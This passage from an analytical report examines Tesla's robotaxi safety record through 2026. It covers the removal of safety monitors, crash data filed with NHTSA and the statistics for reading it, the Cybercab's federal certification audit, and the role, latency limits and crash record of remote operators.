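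| 1 September 2025 | Driver's seat | Austin, after Tesla added highways |
| January 2026 | In a following car | Some rides in Austin |
| By early September 2026 | No monitor in most cars | Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa |
| Still in November 2026 | Driver's seat | San Francisco Bay Area |

Speed is the obvious reason for putting monitors behind the wheel on highways. A car that stops in a lane of 65 mph traffic risks being hit from behind, and a driver can steer it to the shoulder. Electrek suspected a legal motive, because Texas Senate Bill 2807 took effect the same day. The law requires driverless services to use Level 4 or 5 vehicles that can stop safely after a failure. Electrek argued that Tesla could avoid those requirements by operating at Level 2, with an employee supervising from the driver's seat. Electrek reported no explanation from Tesla.

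Two later facts weaken the legal explanation. Around the end of October 2025, Electrek still described monitors with a finger on the stop button, which suggests they stayed in the passenger seat on ordinary streets after the law took effect. Axios' *Feds probe Tesla's Cybercabs; Texas takes back seat* reports that Tesla did not receive its Texas authorization until 24 May 2026. Tesla had begun giving rides with no employee in the car four months earlier.

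Musk announced those rides in January 2026. Hurd (2026) reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* that a passenger's video showed other cars accompanying the robotaxi. People in a following car can see the taxi's position and brake lights, but probably not what its software has detected. They cannot reach its stop button, so they would need a remote control to intervene, and it isn't clear whether Tesla gave them one. Without it, they could help after a crash or when the taxi was stuck, but they could do little to prevent a collision.

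Hurd suggested that a change in the customer software had made Tesla more confident. Some errors used to make FSD hand control to the driver immediately, but a recent build tried to recover instead. On a drive from Los Angeles to New York that month without human takeovers, this function triggered twice and succeeded both times. A driverless car needs something like it, but two successes are a very small sample, and Hurd offered no evidence that the function influenced Tesla's decision.

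Removing the monitors took most of the year. A monitor was present at every crash that Tesla reported from Austin up to March 2026. On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous. By early September Tesla had taken monitors out of most operations outside the Bay Area, where California's permit rules still require them.

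Around then, the service also ran shorter hours, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., in all six cities without monitors. Elluswamy wrote on 4 September that a component of version 15 would allow round-the-clock service. Tesla may therefore have compensated for the missing monitors by restricting the service's hours, though it did not say so. Tesla later extended Austin's hours to midnight, and Model Ys in Dallas have run around the clock since 11 November.

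Tesla has treated monitors as temporary. It leaves miles with monitors out of its robotaxi safety figures, and it designed the Cybercab without a place for a driver. Using monitors temporarily is reasonable, since someone who can stop the car reduces the risk while a company learns a new city's roads. Tesla has not published the standard it used to decide when it had learned enough.

### Errors after the monitors left

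In August 2026 a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless robotaxi that failed to find its way around a curb extension marked with plastic posts. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, the car crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and then drove through the posts and continued the trip. A monitor would have had several seconds to press a stop button. The damage was minor, but the software did not prevent the collision or end the trip afterward.

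Austin's city government logged ten incidents or complaints about Tesla's autonomous vehicles between June 2025 and early September 2026. It classed seven as safety concerns, including failing to yield at a crosswalk, running a flashing red light and driving the wrong way on a temporary one-way street. On 2 September a pedestrian reported that an empty robotaxi on South Congress Avenue came so close that they thought it would hit them. The true number of incidents is probably higher, since many errors go unreported.

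### What Tesla reported to NHTSA

NHTSA's Standing General Order on crash reporting also covers robotaxis, even when another vehicle caused the crash. For most of the first year, Tesla marked the written account of each crash as confidential business information, so readers could see that a Tesla had crashed but not whether it had driven into something or been hit by another car while parked. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nuro gave detailed descriptions, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

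Tesla's crash reports could be incomplete even about the outcome. Five months after a July 2025 crash, the company amended its report to add that someone had suffered minor injuries and gone to hospital.

In May 2026, Tesla refiled its older reports with the accounts of the crashes included. Electrek reported that all 17 crashes, from July 2025 to March 2026, involved a Model Y with the automated system engaged and a monitor present. EVWire put their average speed at 5.9 mph. In one March 2026 crash, which neither a stop button nor a brake pedal could have prevented, a robotaxi was waiting to turn left at a flashing yellow arrow when the vehicle behind it drove forward and hit it.

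In two of the 17 crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control and drove the car into a fence and a construction barricade, respectively. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel both times, which would have put a brake pedal within reach. For the July crash, that is hard to reconcile with Electrek's account that monitors sat in the passenger seat until September 2025, unless Tesla used a different arrangement on drives without passengers.

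The total had reached 43 crashes in NHTSA's data through September, released on 16 November 2026. Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 19 with monitors and 24 without in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). The median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The low median speed fits a slow urban service in which other vehicles often hit the robotaxi.

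Crash rates require mileage, which Tesla has published only occasionally.

| Period | Monitor in the car | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late June to October 2025 | Yes | 4 | 250,000 | 62,500 |
| To mid-February 2026 | Nearly always | 14 | About 800,000 (estimate) | 57,000 |
| 22 January to September 2026 | No | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 80,000 |

EVXL compared the rate in the middle row with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers. Electrek used about one every 200,000 miles, its estimate including crashes that nobody reports to the police. Both comparisons are harsh on Tesla, because a human driver might not record a 1 mph bump in a parking lot at all. Waymo is a better comparison because it reports under the same rules. Electrek's 2025 figures for Waymo, 1,267 crashes and more than 125 million miles, give one crash every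 98,600 miles. Tesla's service was performing worse despite the extra protection of a monitor, which those Waymo cars did not have.

Tesla's driverless mileage has grown faster than its driverless crashes, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than miles. Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. The nine crashes up to July fell within roughly the first 380,000 driverless miles, or one every 42,000. The 15 in August and September fell within about 1.6 million more, or one every 107,000. Late reports could raise the second crash rate, but they would have to more than double it to erase the difference.

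### Separating the monitors from the software

A crash count for cars with monitors reflects the performance of both the software and the monitors. Tesla has published only the total, which equals the number of crashes the cars would have had without monitors, minus those the monitors prevented, plus any the monitors caused, for example by stopping abruptly in front of another car.

The robotaxis had four crashes in their first 250,000 miles. Assume that the monitors caused none of them. If the monitors also prevented none, the software alone would have crashed once every 62,500 miles. If they prevented 16, it would have had 20 crashes, or one every 12,500 miles. The reports to NHTSA would be identical in both cases, although the software alone would have crashed five times as often in the second.

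A count of interventions would narrow this down, but monitors press the button when they are unsure, and the car might have avoided a collision by itself in many of those cases. To estimate how many, a company can replay each recorded scene in a simulator without the intervention and count how often the car hits something. Tesla could probably do this, since it already has a simulator that responds to the driving network's commands. It could then publish the number of interventions, the number of simulated collisions and the miles driven.

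Removing the monitors provides a rougher test. If they had been preventing most crashes, the crash rate should have risen sharply when they left. The rate was one crash per 57,000 miles when nearly every car had a monitor, and about one per 80,000 miles in cars without one. This is modest evidence that monitors were no longer preventing a large share of reportable crashes by mid-2026. The comparison is limited because the software changed in the meantime, Tesla added cities and shortened the hours, and the company could remove monitors first where the driving was easiest. The 800,000-mile figure is also an outside estimate.

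### How much the driverless miles prove

On 22 July 2026, Elluswamy told investors that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents". According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, he said any reported incidents involved other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. Tesla did not define "notable". Two days before his statement, Electrek (2026) had reported a Houston crash in which a remote operator was driving, according to Tesla's account to NHTSA. Tesla may not have considered that crash notable, or may not have counted it against the software.

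Even if the record really was clean, it would only set an upper limit on the rate of serious incidents. If these incidents happen at random at a constant rate of r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e<sup>−rn</sup>. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the rate that makes this probability 5%. Solving e<sup>−rn</sup> = 0.05 gives rn ≈ 3.0, so the rate could be as high as 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

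With 380,000 miles, the 3/n upper bound is one incident every 127,000 miles. At that rate, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would go more than ten years between incidents, but a fleet driving 100,000 miles a week would have one nearly every week. The clean record therefore could not rule out a rate that would be unacceptable for a large service. Using published crash rates, Live in the Future's *A Human Driver Had a 35% Chance of the Same Result* (2026) calculated that a human driver would have had a 34.8% chance of the same clean record and that Tesla needed nearly three times as many miles for a statistically significant result.

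Elluswamy announced one million unsupervised miles on 3 September, which lowers the upper bound on the incident rate to one every 333,000 miles if there had still been no incidents. In its first robotaxi safety report, Tesla gave a total of 3.1 million miles from 22 January to 18 October, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026). Tesla counted no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It also estimated how many of each would have occurred with human drivers over the same distance. The last column shows the probability of no such events if the robotaxis were exactly as safe as those human drivers.

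| Event | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with an injury | 9.1 | About 1 in 9,000 |
| Collision with an airbag deployment | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0.52 | 59% |

If Tesla's estimates are sound, the first two rows are good evidence that the service caused fewer serious collisions than average human drivers would have. The third row is not evidence either way, because an average driver would probably have hit nobody over that distance.

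Tesla's injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla cites one excluded crash in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and an occupant of the other vehicle went to hospital. Excluding it is defensible because the robotaxi was not responsible, but the comparison with human drivers is fair only if Tesla applied the same rule to them. Adding one injury crash to the robotaxis' total would still leave it far below 9.1.

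Tesla's miles were probably also easier than average. The service avoids extreme weather, and under 4% of the miles (113,000 of 3.1 million) were in rain. The count begins in January, when other cars were following some taxis, so it presumably includes trips that employees watched from behind. It also includes trips where remote operators helped. The zeros therefore reflect the driving network together with its operating limits and remaining human support. They are still better evidence about the software than the 2025 figures, because these taxis had nobody inside who could stop them before a collision.

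Estimating how often rare events such as fatal crashes occur takes much more driving. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, nearly 90 times Tesla's October total. Tesla has had no fatal crash in its driverless miles, but even a fleet with a poor fatality rate could easily have driven that far without one.

### The Cybercab and the certification audit

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. A monitor can ride in the car but can't steer it or press a brake pedal. One was on board in August when a Cybercab drove into a water-filled pothole at 5 mph. In 2025 Tesla moved the monitor to the driver's seat for highway trips, but it can't add that safeguard on difficult routes in a Cybercab.

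NHTSA opened an audit of the Cybercab's certification the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency's one-page summary, says the audit will examine the data Tesla used to certify the car under the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS). Among other things, the agency will consider how far Tesla relied on its own decisions that certain standards do not apply to the car. The audit does not evaluate how well the software drives.

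Several standards were written for cars with human drivers. FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes, and others cover the driver's controls, mirrors and stability-control warning lights, according to Volny's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* (2026). The Cybercab lacks the foot control, and Tesla can argue that it would serve no purpose in a car without a driver. NHTSA has some sympathy for that view, since it is rewriting its standards to remove "unnecessary barriers" to purpose-built robotaxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*. But a manufacturer may not ignore a standard because NHTSA intends to change it.

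Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, whose cars also lack a steering wheel, instead obtained an exemption from parts of eight standards. The exemption caps it at 2,500 vehicles a year, and Zoox had to remove or cover its claims of full compliance. Tesla self-certified the Cybercab, so it faces no such cap.

On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 questions. The agency asked whether Tesla had used physical tests, simulation or engineering analysis to establish compliance with each standard. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted a temporary steering wheel and pedals for certification and then removed them, which could break a law against disabling safety equipment. As with the 2023 order about Autopilot, Tesla faces daily fines for inadequate answers, this time up to about $139 million in total.

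Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to treat the whole response as confidential. The public version contains no information on the 21 questions (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). The only substantial public document is a 30-page guide for emergency crews. It explains that Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals are usually test vehicles operating at Level 2 (UA.News, *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*). NHTSA has not found that the car breaks any standard.

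State approval does not settle whether a car complies with federal standards, because Texas authorizes companies rather than vehicle models and relies on the companies to attest that their cars comply. Tesla therefore needed no separate state approval to add Cybercabs to its fleet.

The first Cybercab crash reports also differ depending on whether the car had a driver. By September Tesla had reported eight crashes, four in the robotaxi service and four in test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. The four in the service happened at 5 mph or less and injured nobody. In one, a Cybercab with a passenger drove over a raised edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a curb. The test cars had a collision at 53 mph in Philadelphia and two with minor injuries, one of which led to a hospital stay or visit. Tesla redacted the accounts of all four test-car crashes, so outsiders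 can't tell whether the drivers tried to intervene. Tesla's driverless safety figures leave out these cars, so its count of zero injuries excludes all of its higher-speed Cybercab testing.

Tesla opened Cybercab rides in Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026). Two days earlier, Texas had 773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys registered as Tesla driverless vehicles, though Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that registered cars are not necessarily carrying passengers. Tesla has also invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab, with deliveries planned for December. When a Cybercab runs without a monitor, Tesla's staff can intervene only remotely, over a data link.

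## Remote operators and remote control

Tesla's remote staff, whom the company calls remote assistance operators, work in Austin and Palo Alto, California. They can talk to a robotaxi's passengers, send instructions to its software, and drive it themselves at very low speed. How useful they are as a supervisory layer depends on which of these they are doing, how much delay the data link adds, and whether anyone is watching the car before something goes wrong.

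### Talking, advising and driving

| What the operator does | Delay it can tolerate | Attention it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watches the camera images and talks to riders or police | A second or more, unless the operator is supposed to prevent a collision | Little for answering calls, constant for spotting danger |
| Advises the software, for example by approving a way around a parked truck | Several seconds, if the car waits safely and checks the road again before acting | One car at a time, for seconds or minutes |
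| Steers, accelerates and brakes | A few tenths of a second, and less as speed rises | One car, without a break |

In 2023 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group connected with SAE, published guidance under which a remote assistant may give the car information or suggestions, but the car's software decides how to carry them out safely. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, follows this guidance. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that the trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so neither an employee nor a hacker can drive one from outside.

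Bad advice from a remote assistant can still cause a traffic violation if the software accepts it. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

### What a delay costs

At 40 mph a car covers about 18 meters per second. If the car responds half a second after the operator presses the brake, it travels about 9 meters before it begins to slow. The total delay also includes the time the video takes to travel from the car to the control center.

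A driver in the car who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 9 meters per second squared, stops from 40 mph in about 45 meters. A remote operator with the same reaction time needs about 54 meters if the communication delay to and from the car totals half a second. Delay also makes steering harder, since an operator who can't immediately see the effect of a correction may correct again and make the car weave.

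In the same half second, a car travels 2.2 meters at 10 mph and less than half a meter at 2 mph. Tesla uses low speed, the simplest way to make remote driving tolerable.

Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst-case figure for the delay between the car and the remote operator. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported one-way delays of 100 to 140 milliseconds, but 500 in the worst case. Motional, another robotaxi developer, reported 300 milliseconds from the car to the operator and 80 in the other direction. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that even a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous.

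### Tesla's answers to NHTSA and the Senate

Before Tesla's robotaxi service opened, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025) asked whether staff would drive cars remotely and what limits would apply to them. The request quoted Tesla's announcement of a ride-hailing trial for employees in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, a trial also meant to develop the company's remote assistance. Electrek published NHTSA's questions.

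On 1 July 2025, nine days after the launch, the head of NHTSA's defects office sent Tesla a follow-up email. It asked about the size of the fleet, plans for a public launch and the use of remote operators, and proposed that agency staff take a ride, according to Claims Journal (2025). Tesla replied during meetings with the agency at the end of the month. None of the reply is public because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

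The Senate produced more. On 3 February 2026 Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Tesla, Waymo, Aurora and four other companies. Tesla answered on 26 March. Its letter, signed by its public policy director Karen Steakley, describes a series of steps:

1. The car's software or a rider asks for help.
2. An operator talks to the rider over two-way audio, or advises the car and, if necessary, changes its path.
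3. The operator can also send single commands, such as nudging the car a short distance forward or back, unlocking the doors, rebooting systems or changing the destination.
4. If nothing else has worked, the operator may drive the car directly.

Tesla writes that it does not drive cars remotely "under normal operations" and that remote driving is a last step for "rare cases". It is meant to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for a Tesla employee or an emergency crew to reach it. This matters more for the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, so a police officer can't get in and drive it away.

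Tesla left four of Markey's questions unanswered. They concerned how often cars receive remote help, the delay in the data link, any crashes or near misses involving remote assistance, and internal policies such as the number of cars per operator. Tesla named its two centers but did not say how many people work in them. It said some answers would reveal trade secrets.

The missing answer about crashes matters most, because two robotaxis had already crashed while a remote operator was driving, and Tesla's accounts of both crashes were still confidential.

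All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. On 31 March, Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's remote operations. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) quoted his complaint of "a stunning lack of transparency". He also planned a bill that would set standards for data-link delay and for operators' location and qualifications, and require companies to report on their remote operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

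### A speed cap on the human

In the letter, Tesla says an operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less. The car's automated driving system must grant access, and the operator can then drive no faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla writes that direct control can begin only "from a stationary position", which is slightly stricter.

The 10 mph cap is a hard limit if Tesla enforces it as described, and Tesla has stated it more plainly than any speed limit on the network in its American cars. But the cap restricts the remote operator, who is supposed to be the fallback, and doesn't limit what the network does before the operator takes over. Tesla lists other conditions for remote commands, including acceleration limits and checks on connection quality and the car's health.

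Because of the 2 mph rule, an operator can't take the controls to stop a robotaxi that is about to hit a pedestrian at 35 mph. A remote stop button could help, and would need a far less capable data link than remote steering does. Tesla doesn't mention such a button, but the commands it lists are only examples, so one may exist.

Someone would also have to be watching to press it. Tesla writes that operators monitor a queue of help requests and "do not connect to vehicles at will". Internal software assigns them to a car when the car needs help. So, at least as of March 2026, the car or the rider has to ask for help, and operators are not expected to notice trouble themselves. Nebot and Berrio Perez had described remote staff who could watch the cars and potentially intervene. Tesla may have watched more closely in the early months, or may have a separate group that still does.

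Tesla's rules for remote operators resemble those for professional drivers. Operators must have held a US license for at least three years, keep a clean driving record and pass drug tests. A typical shift includes 7.5 hours of active work, and nobody works more than five days in a row. Software monitors operators for inattention, much as the cabin camera monitors customers, though Tesla does not explain how the software does this. Tesla logs every remote action and audits selected sessions each week.

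Attackers could also target a remote-control system, a risk Aurora's design avoids. Tesla requires operators to identify themselves with a hardware device before connecting, and it encrypts the video and commands.

### Five crashes under remote control

NHTSA's data contain five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
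| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward. The operator accelerated, turned left, climbed a curb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The operator drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The operator was getting the car out of a dead-end street and hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | The operator tried to pass between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and touched the SUV | 0.4 mph |
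| August 2026, Austin | The operator drove down an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster, and hit the dumpster | 1 mph |

All the crashes were minor, though Electrek reports that the July 2025 crash caused an injury that did not need hospital treatment. No passenger was aboard, so the injured person was probably the safety monitor. The speeds are consistent with a 10 mph cap but don't confirm that the cap existed in 2025, because an operator freeing a stuck car would normally drive slowly anyway.

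Engadget reported that the monitor was behind the wheel in the January crash. In its own account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Tesla mentions only that a monitor was "present", which doesn't confirm that detail.

In four of the five cases, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over, according to Motorhead. This is compatible with Level 4, which allows a person to move a car that has stopped safely by itself. The cases also show that the network sometimes cannot finish a trip that a human driver would find awkward but possible.

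Every company told Markey that its software would ignore dangerous guidance from remote staff. But when Tesla operators drove directly, whatever checks remained active did not keep the cars from hitting a fence, a barricade, an SUV and a dumpster. The conditions Tesla lists for remote commands do not include a check for obstacles. Automatic emergency braking works only above about 3 mph, so it could not have been expected to help in the three slowest crashes. Obstacle-Aware Acceleration is designed for low speeds, but Tesla has not disclosed whether it works under remote control.

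Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows*, points out that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which has to be true because companies file these reports only after a crash. Five crashes would be an alarming one in 20 takeovers if Tesla's operators had taken over 100 times, but one in 10,000 if they had taken over 50,000 times. The reports don't show how many takeovers there were, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) acknowledges that nobody outside Tesla can calculate a rate.

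Motorhead's more useful comparison is with Waymo and Zoox, whose more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 include none in which a remote operator was driving. Waymo says it doesn't drive cars remotely at all, so the difference probably reflects design choices more than the skill of Tesla's operators. A car that only takes advice from remote staff may still get stuck and need someone to fetch it, which inconveniences riders and can block traffic.

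The way Tesla fills in crash report forms can mislead anyone who uses the data to judge the software. Tesla marked its automated system as engaged in all five crashes. Only the three most recent reports list a remote operator in the driver field, and the other two mention the operator only in the written account. The five make up almost 12% of the 43 robotaxi crashes reported through September 2026, and a fair count of the network's own errors would exclude them.

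### What Waymo disclosed

Waymo's reply to Markey shows how much a company can publish. It gave a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centers and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. It also reported about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars, and fewer cars per agent counting only those on the road. Waymo described a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph with fixed steering angles, and said it had never used the tool outside training. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, has checked whether Waymo's program stays within the industry's definition of remote assistance.

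Waymo withheld several of the same details as Tesla, including how often its cars request help and its official number of cars per operator.

### What the missing numbers would show

The number of cars per operator determines how closely each car can be watched. An operator assigned to a single moving car could act as a remote safety monitor, although the data link would make them slower to react than someone on board. An operator responsible for 40 cars can only answer requests for help. If each car made one two-minute request an hour, ten cars would keep an operator busy for 20 minutes of each hour, but 40 cars would need 80 minutes, so requests would pile up. A power cut that darkened traffic lights across a city could make many cars need help at once and overload a staff that is adequate on a normal day.

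Response time determines whether a remote operator can help the car avoid a danger. A car at 40 mph covers about 180 meters in ten seconds. If Tesla's operators take that long to answer, the car has to stop safely on its own before they can help. The wait can also be dangerous if the car stops on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine, so the slowest responses matter more than the average. Waymo puts its average at "a matter of seconds", while Tesla has published no figure.

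Tesla's record of 3.1 million driverless miles would be much weaker evidence of the software's ability if a person stepped in every ten miles than if someone did so every 10,000. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that companies hide how often their cars ask for help because the figure would reveal how limited their systems are, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

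The companies reasonably reply that a raw count can mislead. Waymo's cars sometimes ask for confirmation when they could safely proceed, and they resolve most requests before a human answers, so a cautious system might ask more often than a reckless one. Markey allowed for this by also asking what share of sessions changed the car's driving plan. For Tesla, the most informative figure would be the number of times an operator drove the car directly, since Tesla already logs every remote action and describes these cases as rare.

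Safety depends most on who notices the problem. A car can request help when its software detects that it is stuck, but it would not do so if it had misread a red light as green, because the request depends on the same perception that produced the error. Remote staff who wait for requests would learn of the mistake only after the fact. A passenger, if there is one, might call, but probably not in time.

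By Tesla's description, remote staff mainly free cars that have already stopped. This could prevent some harm, such as when they move a car out of a traffic lane before another vehicle hits it. They could act as a check on the network while it is driving only if some of them watched cars continuously and could order a stop. Tesla has not disclosed whether either is the case.

Markey asked what happens when the connection fails, and Tesla did not answer. A robotaxi under remote control at 10 mph travels 4.5 meters each second it continues without instructions. Tesla says it checks the connection before accepting commands, but a mobile connection can drop a moment later. A sensible design would stop the car automatically, but outsiders could test whether Tesla's does only if the company let them interrupt the connection.
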